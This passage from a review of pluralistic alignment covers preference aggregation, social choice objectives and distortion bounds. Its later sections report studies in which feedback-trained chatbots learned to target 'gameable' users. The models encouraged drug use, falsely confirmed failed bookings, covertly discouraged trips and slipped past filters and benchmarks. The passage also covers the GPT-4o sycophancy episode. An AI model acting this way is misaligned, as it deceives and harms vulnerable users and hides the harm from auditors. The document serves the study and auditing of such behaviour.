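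Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, state the general proposition that when annotators differ, pairwise preferences don't identify the distribution of preferences among them, and rankings of three or more responses are necessary. An and Du report a similar conclusion from Chidambaram and colleagues, whose title refers to the necessity of ternary preferences. Saravanan and colleagues describe that work as studying which preferences each kind of feedback can identify, and their own repeat test as addressing the more basic question of whether the disagreement persists.

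Rankings without noise don't show how strongly people prefer one reply to another, so they aren't enough to determine the average reward. If the rankings are noisy, the estimate depends on the Plackett–Luce model being right and on the assumed number of types. Ranking three long replies is also more work than choosing between two, and tired annotators may order the last two carelessly.

### Two answers from the same person

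A designer who only wants the average reward may need less information, but Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that noiseless anonymous comparisons can't reveal it. Shirali and colleagues extend this result to any continuous model of choice, and show that a little information about which answers came from the same person allows a partial correction.

Let d be the average reward gap between two replies, V the variance of that gap across people, and σ the logistic function. The share of people who choose the first reply is approximately

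σ(d) + ½ σ″(d) V.

A pooled learner uses only the first term. The second accounts for the flattening of the logistic curve, which makes a pooled learner understate strong preferences. Anonymous answers aren't enough to estimate V, but pairs of answers from the same person are, even if the two answers are to different questions. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict the chance that one person makes both choices, then apply it to pairs in which both questions are the same. This avoids asking people a question again when they may remember their first answer, but it relies on the model generalising well.

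Suppose 40% of people prefer A by 2 and 60% prefer B by 1, so the average gap is 0.2 in favour of A. A pooled learner fits a gap of 0.055. With V estimated this way, the correction raises the fitted gap to 0.086. Doubling the correction happens to bring it to 0.20, which matches the average. Shirali and colleagues also found in a simulation that a correction stronger than the theory suggests worked better. Their simulation had three equally common types of people who wanted different things, and the average reward was highest near two outer options. DPO favoured the middle, while the corrected version favoured the outer options.

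The approximation becomes unreliable when people differ a lot. When V exceeds about 4 and d is near 0, the formula wrongly implies that raising a reply's average reward makes fewer people choose it.

### Consistency against sample size

A method is consistent if it converges to the right answer as the data grow. Shirali and colleagues find a consistent method for training a policy on the average reward when someone of each type labels every pair of replies. The method keeps only the pairs on which all types agree.

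To see why this works, suppose two equally common types have reward gaps of +2 and −1 in favour of A. Both choose A with probability 0.881 × 0.269 = 0.237, and both choose B with probability 0.119 × 0.731 = 0.087. The ratio of these probabilities is e, so the log-odds among unanimous answers equal the sum of the gaps, 2 − 1 = 1. Dividing by the number of types gives the average gap, 0.5. This holds for any number of types that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

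However, the method discards every disagreement, which here means 68% of the labelled pairs. If there were ten types and everyone were close to indifferent, it would keep only about 0.2% of the pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types that follow the Bradley–Terry model, any consistent loss function that works directly on the policy has to discard the disagreements.

They tested the method by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on real chatbot conversations with three types of simulated annotators, who preferred long, medium and short text. The ordinary reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test cases and the new one on 93.9%. For policies trained directly, the new method raised agreement from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, they repeatedly sampled simulated answers for each pair until all three types agreed. The test therefore shows the method's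 benefit but leaves out its main drawback, which is that real annotators would have to supply all the discarded answers.

Designers can avoid the waste with a less direct approach: train a reward model for each type, average the models' scores, and use the average to relabel the data before training the policy. This approach is consistent and uses every answer, provided that each type's reward can be learned, but it takes more computation and memory. Both approaches require designers to know everyone's type.

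### Response times

Response times can show how strongly people prefer one option to another, even when the people are anonymous, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology to estimate preferences from these times. In the model, a person accumulates evidence about whether option A or B is better. The running total starts at 0 and drifts at a rate v, equal to the reward of A minus the reward of B, with random noise. The person chooses A if the total reaches +b first, or B if it reaches −b first.

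The chance of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(−2bv)), which is the Bradley–Terry model again. The average time to decide is (b/v) tanh(bv). With b = 1, someone who is indifferent takes 1 unit of time on average, while someone with a gap of 3 takes 0.33. For a given person, the time doesn't depend on which option they choose.

The estimator converts each answer's time t into a number w(t) and gives it a plus sign for A or a minus sign for B. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that exactly one smooth function w makes the average of these signed numbers equal v for a person with any gap v. With b = 1, it gives these values:

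| Response time t | w(t) |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.00 |

For quick answers, w(t) is close to b/t − 1/b. A very quick choice of A counts as a large gap in favour of A, and a slow choice counts as almost no gap. Each answer is a poor estimate of one person's gap, but averaging these estimates over many people gives the population's average gap, however tastes are distributed.

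The threshold b is unknown, so the method estimates it from the fastest responses, whose frequency depends mostly on how far the total has to travel and hardly at all on v. The paper proves that the resulting estimate of the average gap is consistent, even if each person answers only once. The same holds for the average feature weights if rewards are linear. Drawing on a bound by Gölz and colleagues, the paper adds that when the reliability β is 5, the best possible average reward can, in the worst case, be about 2.5 times what a learner achieves from choices alone. With response times, this shortfall vanishes as the data grow.

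In simulations with an unknown threshold, the error of the Bradley–Terry estimate eventually stopped falling, while the error of the new estimate kept shrinking. The test on real data used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and 10 units of money after a delay of 1 to 365 days. The target was the average of the feature weights fitted to each participant separately. Each estimator used samples of up to 5,000 choices, with no record of who made each choice. With the largest samples, the cosine similarity to the target was about 0.998 using response times (an angle of about 3.6 degrees) and 0.993–0.994 using choices alone (about 6.5 degrees).

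This is an improvement on a problem with only two weights, where the ordinary method was already close. Chatbot data would be a much harder test because someone has to read two replies before comparing them, and a long reply would make a strong preference look weak. With b = 1, adding 0.25 units of reading time to an answer that took 0.25 reduces its value from 3 to 1. The paper includes an adjustment for such delays, but standard preference datasets don't record response times, so designers would have to start collecting them.

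The method also assumes that everyone has the same threshold, b. Suppose one person is twice as cautious as the others, with b = 2, and has a gap of 1. A learner that assumes b = 1 will interpret her slow answers as a lack of interest and record an average gap of about 0.14. Since the estimate of b comes from the fastest responses, it will be close to the value for the least cautious people. If cautious and impulsive people have different tastes, the estimated average will lean toward the tastes of impulsive people. The paper lists varying thresholds as future work.

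### Anchor labels for models of variance

To determine the means and variances in distributional preference learning, Fang and colleagues add labels for a low and a high quality threshold, as described earlier. They train one network, with separate outputs for mean and variance, on the comparisons and labels together. A setting controls how much weight the labels get relative to the comparisons.

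The labels helped separate quality from disagreement. Adding them weakened the strong correlation between the estimated means and standard deviations. In the paper's analysis, the error depends on the size of the smaller of the two datasets, so collecting more comparisons eventually stops helping if there are few labels. In practice, using half the labels reduced accuracy only slightly.

These are some results for reward models built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and tested on the benchmarks RewardBench and PPE-P. Skywork, an existing reward model, supplied the labels in the last row of each group.

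| Training data | Model | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Bradley–Terry | 71.7% | 59.3% |
| MultiPref | Mean and variance, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% |
| MultiPref | Mean and variance, Skywork anchors | 82.1% | 56.3% |
| HelpSteer3 | Bradley–Terry | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | Mean and variance, no anchors | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| HelpSteer3 | Mean and variance, Skywork anchors | 82.7% | 63.0% |

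With both datasets, the anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench, but with MultiPref the ordinary model did better on PPE-P. Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of several replies, then scored the picks with a stronger reward model. Picks based on a low quantile of the reward scored higher than picks based on the mean, which supports being cautious about divisive replies. Neither test measures whether the estimated variance matches real disagreement among people.

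People who label replies would probably disagree about what counts as "good", just as PRISM participants used the same rating scale in different ways. If annotators got the same reward from a reply but had different thresholds, some would label it good and others wouldn't, and the model would treat this as disagreement about the reply. Designers could reduce the error by having each annotator label many replies and estimating each annotator's thresholds, which again requires a record of who gave which label.

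### Which method the data allow

Designers can combine the methods, for instance by using partial pooling for regular users and the group's estimate for new ones. The table lists the strongest method each kind of data can support.

| Available data | Defensible method | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many answers from each known person | Partial pooling | Each person's reward | Pulls unusual people toward the group |
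| Several answers per person, with signs of separate camps | Latent types fitted by EM | Each type's reward and who probably belongs to it | The number of types is partly a guess |
| Comparisons plus informative facts about each person | Low-rank personal rewards | A personal mixture of shared reward functions | Misses tastes outside the shared functions |
| Several demonstrations per person | Multi-intention or multitask Bayesian IRL | Rewards by type or by person | Depends on the features and the prior |
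| Two linked answers per person | Corrected DPO | Roughly the average reward | Unreliable when people differ a lot |
| Answers from every known type on every pair | A reward model per type, then an average | The average reward | Costs more training and requires known types |
| Anonymous rankings of three or more | Latent types with a ranking model | Types and their sizes | Depends on the assumed noise and number of types |
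| Anonymous comparisons with response times | Drift-diffusion estimator | The average reward | Assumes a shared threshold |
| Anonymous comparisons with two quality labels per reply | Anchor-guided variance model | How divisive each reply is | Confuses different standards with different tastes |
| Anonymous comparisons only | Pooled learner | Roughly a Borda ranking | Can't recover the average or who wants what |

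## Choosing an objective when people want different things

An agent with a perfect estimate of everyone's reward function would still need a rule for deciding what to maximise. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several possible rules, including weighting people by population, maximising the welfare of the worst-off, choosing at random and letting users choose, and notes that they reflect different priorities. The rules can lead to different choices even in a very small example.

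### One chatbot, two groups of users

Suppose a chatbot can answer questions about medicines with a short, medium or long reply. Hurried users, who make up 60%, like short replies best. The other 40% are careful users who are managing complicated treatments, and a short reply is no use to them.

| Reply | Worth to hurried users | Worth to careful users | Average | Worth to the worse-off group | Borda count |
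|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Medium | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Long | 1 | 10 | 4.6 | 1 | 0.43 |

The long reply has the highest average reward, the medium reply is best for the worse-off group, and the short reply has the highest Borda count if people answer without noise.

A Nash equilibrium over pairwise preferences also selects the short reply. This rule sets up a game between two policies, in which each policy's score is the share of people who prefer its reply to the other's. No rival can score more than half against the equilibrium policy. Here 60% of people prefer the short reply to each of the others, so the equilibrium policy always gives it.

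A reply is Pareto-optimal if no alternative is better for one group without being worse for the other. All three replies are Pareto-optimal, so someone still has to choose among them. With a separate policy for each person, the chatbot gives hurried users short replies and careful users long ones, for an average of 7.

### Average reward and the worst-off group

To maximise the average, a designer must compare units of reward between people. If careful users' reward values were all divided by ten, those users would still answer every noiseless comparison the same way, but the short reply would have the highest average. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* connects this problem to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting procedure meets certain basic conditions of efficiency and fairness. The paper cites a 1977 result by d'Aspremont and Gevers that averaging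 becomes possible once utilities are comparable between people. The paper's method gets a common unit by assuming that everyone has the same decision threshold.

Hurried users lose under this rule, even though they are the majority. The case for it is that careful users gain much more from a long reply than hurried users lose. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) treats satisfying users on average as a minimal requirement for a system that serves people with different preferences.

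Maximising the reward of the worst-off group requires reward levels, rather than units, to be comparable across groups. If every reply were worth 5 more to careful users, the long reply would still have the highest average, but the worst-off rule would switch from medium to short. The rule protects minorities that a majority vote would not, but its choice doesn't depend on group size. With the original rewards, it would select the medium reply even if only 1% of users were careful, and the other 99% would each lose 1 compared with the short reply.

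A designer can also maximise the average while guaranteeing each group a minimum. If every group must get at least 2, the best policy gives a long reply two-thirds of the time and a medium one otherwise, for an average of 4.4. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* tests such minimums on Community Alignment, using choices by 2,387 annotators. Ordinary pooled training, random dictatorship and maximising the average each actively harmed some annotators.

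### Borda, Nash and proportional rules

Borda and Nash don't require comparing rewards between people, because they use only the shares of people who prefer one option to another. Neither objective selects the long reply that careful users prefer, however highly those users value it.

The case for Borda is that it favours options that *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls "consistently acceptable" against many others, like option B in the earlier Borda examples. If careful users liked medium replies best and long ones second, Borda would select medium, but Nash would still select short. Defenders of Nash value that it handles cycles. In the earlier cycle among three equal groups, Nash chooses each option a third of the time, whereas the fitted rewards are all equal and give no guidance.

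*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) objects that both rules can ignore nearly half the population. If 50.1% of people prefer one of two options, both rules always choose it. Random dictatorship would choose each group's favourite with a probability equal to the group's size, but those sizes can't be worked out from pairwise shares. The shares in the chatbot example would be the same if 60% of people liked short replies best and the other 40% liked medium ones best.

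The proposed alternative takes each option's lowest share of support in any comparison, which is the largest share of people who could have it as their favourite. It then sets each option's probability in proportion to this limit. In the example, the limits are 60%, 40% and 40%, so the chatbot gives short replies 43% of the time and the other two 29% each. Medium replies get 29% although they are nobody's favourite, because the comparisons can't rule out that some people like them best.

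Kim and colleagues tested the rules on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. A pooled learner's choices beat a random film in 78% of comparisons, and Nash learning's did so in 77%, but both methods gave some groups' favourites zero probability. The proportional rule's choices won only 60% of comparisons, but it gave every group's favourite at least about 49% of the probability that the group's size would justify.

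### How much average reward voting can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, again the worst-case ratio of the best possible reward to the reward achieved. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone answers with Bradley–Terry noise of the same reliability β. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

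even with unlimited data. D is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10. It rises with β because more consistent answers reveal less about how strongly people feel.

To see where the limit comes from, take β = 5 and many options. Suppose 19.9% of people value one special option at 1 and the rest at 0, while everyone else values the special option at 0 and the others at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses the special option, and the majority chooses against it only 62% of the time, so every comparison between two options splits 50:50. The special option has an average value of 0.199 and the others 0.080, but a learner can't tell them apart from the comparisons. With many options, it will probably pick one of the others and achieve only about 40% of the highest possible average.

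Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the equilibrium, matches this limit exactly. The proof by Gölz and colleagues starts from a bound on the share of people who prefer option x to option y:

share − ½ ≤ β × (L × average reward of x − ℓ × average reward of y),

where L = 1/4 and ℓ = (1/(1 + e^−β) − ½)/β. The two constants reflect the steepest slope of the logistic curve and its average slope between 0 and β. The equilibrium policy gets at least half the votes against any rival, including the policy with the best average. With the equilibrium policy as x and the best policy as y, the left side is at least 0, so the best average can't exceed L/ℓ times the average that Nash learning achieves. That ratio is D.

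Borda does worse. Its distortion is at most D², and for large β it is at least about β, which is twice that of Nash learning. Ordinary training from human feedback can do worse still, because it keeps the new model close to the original one. Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which its distortion under this constraint grows exponentially with β. Its distortion has no limit if the two options in a comparison are not sampled independently.

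For example, take β = 5 and options A, B and C. Suppose 3% of people value B at 1 and both A and C at 0, while the other 97% value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0. B wins 3.6% of its comparisons with C, and A wins 3.2%. If nearly all comparisons involve C, the learner gives B a higher reward than A. If the original model almost never produces C and the new model must stay close to it, training moves the model towards B, even though B's average value across people is 0.03 and A's is 0.194.

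*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that, when fitted rewards are clipped to a fixed range, the exponential loss comes from comparing replies that the original model rarely produces. If the compared replies come from the original model, distortion grows only in proportion to β, as it does for Nash learning, though the constant may be larger. Designers can therefore avoid the worst cases without abandoning ordinary training.

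### Keeping several policies

Another approach is to train a set of policies and postpone the choice among them. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, do this without knowing who belongs to which group. They start with a random pool of candidate reward functions or policies and repeat these steps:

1. Put the recorded preferences in random order.
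2. Go through them one at a time, keeping only the candidates that agree with each. If none agrees, keep them all.
3. Copy the survivor into the next pool, and repeat with new orders until that pool is full.
4. Add small random changes to the new pool.

When two preferences conflict, the one that comes first in the order prevails, so different orders select different candidates. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, without noise, the best policy for each hidden group is Pareto-optimal with respect to the recorded preferences. But a Pareto-optimal policy isn't necessarily the best one for any group. In the chatbot example, if the pool contains every ranking and each pair appears equally often, about 32% of selections put the medium reply first, although nobody ranks it first. Such a policy may be a good compromise, but its presence in the Pareto-optimal set doesn't show that a group wants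 it.

In experiments with two simulated groups, the method found a policy for each in a grid world where one group preferred the top door and the other the bottom door. The comparison method served only one group. In robot tasks where one group wanted safe movements and the other wanted speed, the method found better policies for each group and better compromises between them.

In the jailbreak test described earlier, its reward models preferred the harmful reply 17.6% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the standard model. Ranking replies by the 10th percentile of their rewards across the set lowered the rate to 15.0%, slightly worse than the best distributional model's 13.4%. Researchers created the groups in all these experiments, so the results don't show that the method can find groups that form naturally.

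A set of complete reward functions records whether the same users like different replies, which a separate spread of rewards for each reply does not. Suppose two replies in a conversation are each worth 1 to half the users and 0 to the rest. If the same half likes both, those users get a total of 2 and the others get 0. If each half likes a different reply, everyone gets 1, even though the spread for each reply is the same as before.

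In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) propose a set of reward functions in which the share favoring each option in a comparison equals the share of annotators who prefer it. They prove that a small set can match the annotators approximately, with a size that depends on the accuracy required and not on the number of annotators. Designers who want to serve individuals from such a set still need some answers from each user to choose the right reward function.

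### A policy for each group or person

Giving each person a separate policy avoids the need to compare rewards between people, and nobody has to accept someone else's preferred option. This works for the length of a chatbot's replies, but not for things people share, such as a room's temperature or a batch of vaccines. It also requires knowing what each person wants.

Groups are a practical substitute when each person has given only one answer. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a policy for each group and blend these policies for people who belong to several groups. With enough data, every group's distortion is at most D, measured against the best single policy for that group. The guarantee improves if a group's members share a favourite, but not if membership is unrelated to taste. This is a concern because personal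 characteristics explained very little of how people rated replies in PRISM.

The test used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with six overlapping groups based on characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. Each person supplied one comparison, simulated from the ratings. The figures are the distortion for the worst-off group, so lower is better.

| Method | Distortion for the worst-served group |
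|---|---|
| Group policies | 1.08 |
| Same method with one policy for everyone | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |
| Equal chance of each coffee | 1.12 |

Both methods that learned one policy for everyone raised the overall average compared with a random coffee, but made several groups worse off. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly using held-out data, so the benefit could be smaller for groups chosen without it.

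### What people gain by misreporting

When people share an objective, they have a reason to misreport what they want, and which lie helps them depends on the rule for choosing the objective. In the examples below, a whole group coordinates its lies.

- **Average reward.** Hurried users claim that a short reply is worth 10 to them. Its average rises to 6, so they get short replies instead of long ones.
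- **Worst-off group.** Careful users claim that a medium reply is worth nothing to them. The long reply, worth at least 1 to everyone, now wins.
- **Borda count.** Careful users claim to prefer medium replies to long ones. Medium then wins, and they get 4 instead of 0.
- **Nash equilibrium.** Careful users can't change the result, because 60% of people still prefer the short reply to each of the others.

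The film experiment agrees with the last two cases. A group that misreported raised its favourite's probability by 6.1 percentage points on average under the pooled learner and by 1.2 under Nash learning. A version of the proportional rule reduced the gain to less than 0.1. (Mechanisms against misreporting can reduce it too, at the costs described earlier.)

People have less reason to lie when each person gets a separate policy, because hurried users who claim to want long replies will get long replies. Some reason remains if the system uses one person's answers to estimate another's rewards, or if people can claim membership of a group that gets better service. But separate policies also give the agent a detailed model of each person, and if it earns reward from their approval, it can fit its behaviour to their weaknesses. For example, it could flatter only the users who reward flattery.

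### Asking or abstaining

If the chatbot doesn't know which group a user belongs to, it can ask whether she wants a short or a long reply. A correct answer raises the average from 4.6 to 7, so asking is worthwhile as long as the question itself lowers the average by less than 2.4. One question about length also reveals much less about a person than a full profile of her tastes would.

Asking helps less when everyone must live with the same result. Suppose 60% of people value an action at 5, the other 40% value it at −10, and everyone values doing nothing at 0. The action's average value is −1, so the average and worst-off rules both favour abstaining, but Borda and Nash favour acting. Designers who want an agent to hold back when groups are opposed therefore can't rely on a majority vote. They could require the agent to refer such decisions to the people affected or to an institution that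 represents them.

Abstaining can also favour one side. If a chatbot avoids mentioning the Pell Grant because users disagree about it, it doesn't inform the students who need the money. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends that researchers report what a safety rule restricts, who defined it and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. The same information would help people judge a rule about when to abstain.

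## Checking a trained model for behaviour aimed at particular users

Designers who settle on a good objective can rarely train on it directly, so they train on a proxy. For chatbots, one proxy that is easy to collect is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that users leave. In the vaccine game, the agent shared its principal's reward and had no incentive to harm her. A model rewarded for a user's ratings does have an incentive to harm the user if harmful replies sometimes get good ratings, and it gets more reward if it can tell which users rate such replies well.

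Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in 2024, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users. There were four settings:

- **Therapy.** The user describes a problem such as gambling or drug use and wants encouragement to carry on.
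- **Booking.** The user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error.
- **Advice.** The user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who try it enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
- **Politics.** The user asks a question that gives away their own views.

The simulated users rated replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which needs only single replies marked good or bad, then made the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely. The updated model held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

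In the first experiments, all the users rewarded harmful behaviour. At first the model gave almost no harmful replies outside the advice setting, but it began to after a few rounds. In the therapy setting, it encouraged violence, theft and drug use. In the booking setting, it told users that failed bookings had gone through. It left out the risks when giving advice, and agreed with political views however extreme they were. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful, and a second training method gave similar results more slowly.

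### When only 2% of users are exploitable

Most people who confide in a therapy chatbot probably wouldn't reward it for encouraging a relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of "gameable" users, who gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and users who preferred sound advice. Each conversation began with notes that described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

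Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating everyone else properly. In one example, a man who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks a model trained with 10% gameable users whether to take a little to get through his shifts. Two versions of the prompt differ only in the lines about his character. The model told him to take the drug when those lines described him as dependent, and suggested exercise or meditation in the other version.

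The training pooled everyone's feedback into one model, but the model still learned to target users because the notes in each prompt showed which kind of user was speaking. Paid annotators are harder to target because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

The notes may have made the task too easy, since calling someone gullible almost announces that manipulation will work. In follow-up tests, half the users were gameable and the model had to rely on other cues:

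- When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour (red for gameable users and blue for the rest), the model learned to target people even faster.
- Without notes, and with opening messages that were hard to tell apart, it struggled in one-turn conversations but not in two-turn ones.
- When the opening messages were identical, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

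These tests don't show that a model would identify a 2% minority from faint cues. Suppose a harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by as much as it lowers anyone else's. The reply then raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, a cue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users to meet that condition. A note about gullibility could be that informative, but a turn of phrase probably isn't. Williams and colleagues also expect the 75% and 20% to change with the share of gameable users.

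### Safety data, filters and benchmarks

Mixing ordinary safety training into every round had little effect on the harm, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total.

Filtering the training data worked better, but not reliably. Williams and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of the filter, including one with a written list of principles and one that graded harm from 1 to 5, and none was best in every setting. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the overtly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

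In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. It learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter missed much of this, although it was instructed that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deceptive. A user may eventually discover that a ticket doesn't exist, but is less likely to discover that the chatbot had a reason to discourage the trip.

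Standard benchmarks also mostly failed to detect the change. Scores on two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test often stayed the same even after training in which all users were gameable. After training with 2% gameable users, the scores matched those of the original model. One of the sycophancy tests adds a user's guess to a quiz question and checks whether the model's answer changes. It contains no notes about a dependent user, so it lacks the cue that triggers the harmful behaviour. Safety data improved the benchmark scores without removing the harm in the therapy setting, which could give a developer false confidence.

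Asking the model to write out its reasoning before answering didn't help much either. The reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so auditors shouldn't treat it as proof that the model does or doesn't target particular users.

### Vulnerability is not a difference in reward

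The simulated users differ in how easily a chatbot can win them over, which isn't the same as wanting different things. Suppose two gamblers would both be better off stopping. One rates encouragement to gamble 9 and sound advice 4, while the other rates them 2 and 8. This difference would probably persist if they rated the replies again. But as with the annotators who disagreed about South Africa's president, personalising would serve one of them badly, because the first gambler would get more encouragement to gamble.

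More ratings wouldn't correct this mistake, because the ratings are a poor guide to what is good for the first gambler. An auditor needs a standard of harm other than ratings. When people really want different things, treating them differently can serve them well, as when hurried users get short replies and careful users get long ones.

The simulations also simplify a good deal. The booking tool always fails, and harmful choices in the advice setting lead to good experiences. The conversations last only one or two turns, and training over as many as ten turns was too unstable to increase the harm much. Williams and colleagues did not use real users, partly for ethical reasons. They point instead to a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people who were judging their answers to factual and coding questions. That study is evidence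 for the general mechanism, but not for the targeting of a small group.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case from a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI completed the rollout on 25 April 2025 and began reversing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

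The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

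OpenAI's checks before launch resembled the ones that failed in the simulations. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users.

This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and it gives no breakdown by user group. OpenAI released several changes at once, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from user feedback. The behaviour was noticeable enough for OpenAI to recognise the problem within two days of the full rollout. If a model misbehaved only with a small minority of users, the problem could take much longer to catch.

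### Other evidence from real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reports a more controlled test. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which chatbot replies would get a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that users leave on about one reply in a thousand. They then trained chatbots with different weights on that prediction and randomly assigned users to them.

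The heaviest weight raised Love reactions by 28%, but the model's helpfulness score fell by 16% and its safety score also fell. The model wrote "bye" in 2.8% of replies, up from 0.72%. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the reward favoured ending conversations early. Removing unsafe examples from the reward model's data made little difference to its bias against proper refusals.

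Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The experiment confirms that training on real reactions can distort a model's behaviour, and that the effects vary by type of conversation. But Han and colleagues didn't compare groups of users, so the results don't show whether the model treated some people worse than others who asked for the same thing.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They used language models to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which a user handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1%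 of those about software.

About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and flagged behaviour became more common as vulnerability increased. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe flags got thumbs-ups more often than usual. Training on such ratings could therefore reward the flagged behaviour. Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings might also reflect a genuine wish to defer.

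These results don't show that Claude had learned to target vulnerable people. Vulnerable people may raise subjects on which any chatbot would do worse, and the study didn't compare identical requests from different people. The results do suggest that auditors shouldn't wait for complaints, because most of the people who had come to believe a distorted story and acted on it still believed it and expressed no regret in the conversation.

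Other experiments cast some doubt on the idea that only a small minority of users is exploitable. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, and that no measured trait significantly changed this effect. If nearly everyone rewards flattery a little, training will make a model flatter nearly everyone, as seems to have happened with GPT-4o. The same model could flatter most people mildly and seriously harm the few who reward harmful behaviour.

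### Why averages mislead

Suppose 2% of users are gameable and 90% of the replies they get are harmful, while everyone else gets good replies. Then only 1.8% of all replies are harmful. An auditor who reads one reply from each of 100 random conversations will find no harmful replies 16% of the time (0.982¹⁰⁰). About 57% of the time, the auditor will find only one or two, which are easy to dismiss as ordinary errors.

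| Conversations sampled | Harmful replies | Chance that 100 contain none | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 user in 300 gameable | 0.3% | 74% | About 1,000 |
| Random, 2% of users gameable | 1.8% | 16% | 165 |
| Users flagged by a rough screen | 14% | Under 1 in a million | 20 |
| Gameable users only | 90% | Practically zero | 2 |

The rough screen in the third row starts from the 2% population. It flags 90% of gameable users but also 10% of everyone else, so only about 16% of the people it flags are gameable. It still reduces the number of conversations to read from 165 to 20.

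Average satisfaction can rise when a model becomes more harmful. If users give a thumbs-up to half of all replies, and harmful encouragement raises that rate to 90% among the gameable 2% of users, the overall rate rises from 50% to 50.8%. A test based only on this average would favour the more harmful model.

### Pairing prompts that differ in one trait

Sampling by group shows which users get harmful replies, but not whether the model is responding to the user or to the subject of the message. An auditor can test this by sending the model pairs of messages that are identical except for one trait of the user.

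Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, did this with 15 models posing as customer-service assistants in 540 everyday scenarios. For example, one customer writes that money is extremely tight, while an otherwise identical customer writes that money is not an issue. Some assistants also had hidden instructions to sell the option that the model wouldn't normally recommend. The researchers counted how often a reply used the customer's situation to push that option, and calculated

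targeting = (rate for vulnerable customers with the goal − rate without it) − (the same difference for the matched customers).

If the rate rises from 2% to 12% for vulnerable customers and from 1% to 3% for the others, targeting is 10 − 2 = 8 percentage points. The subtraction removes any general increase in pushiness.

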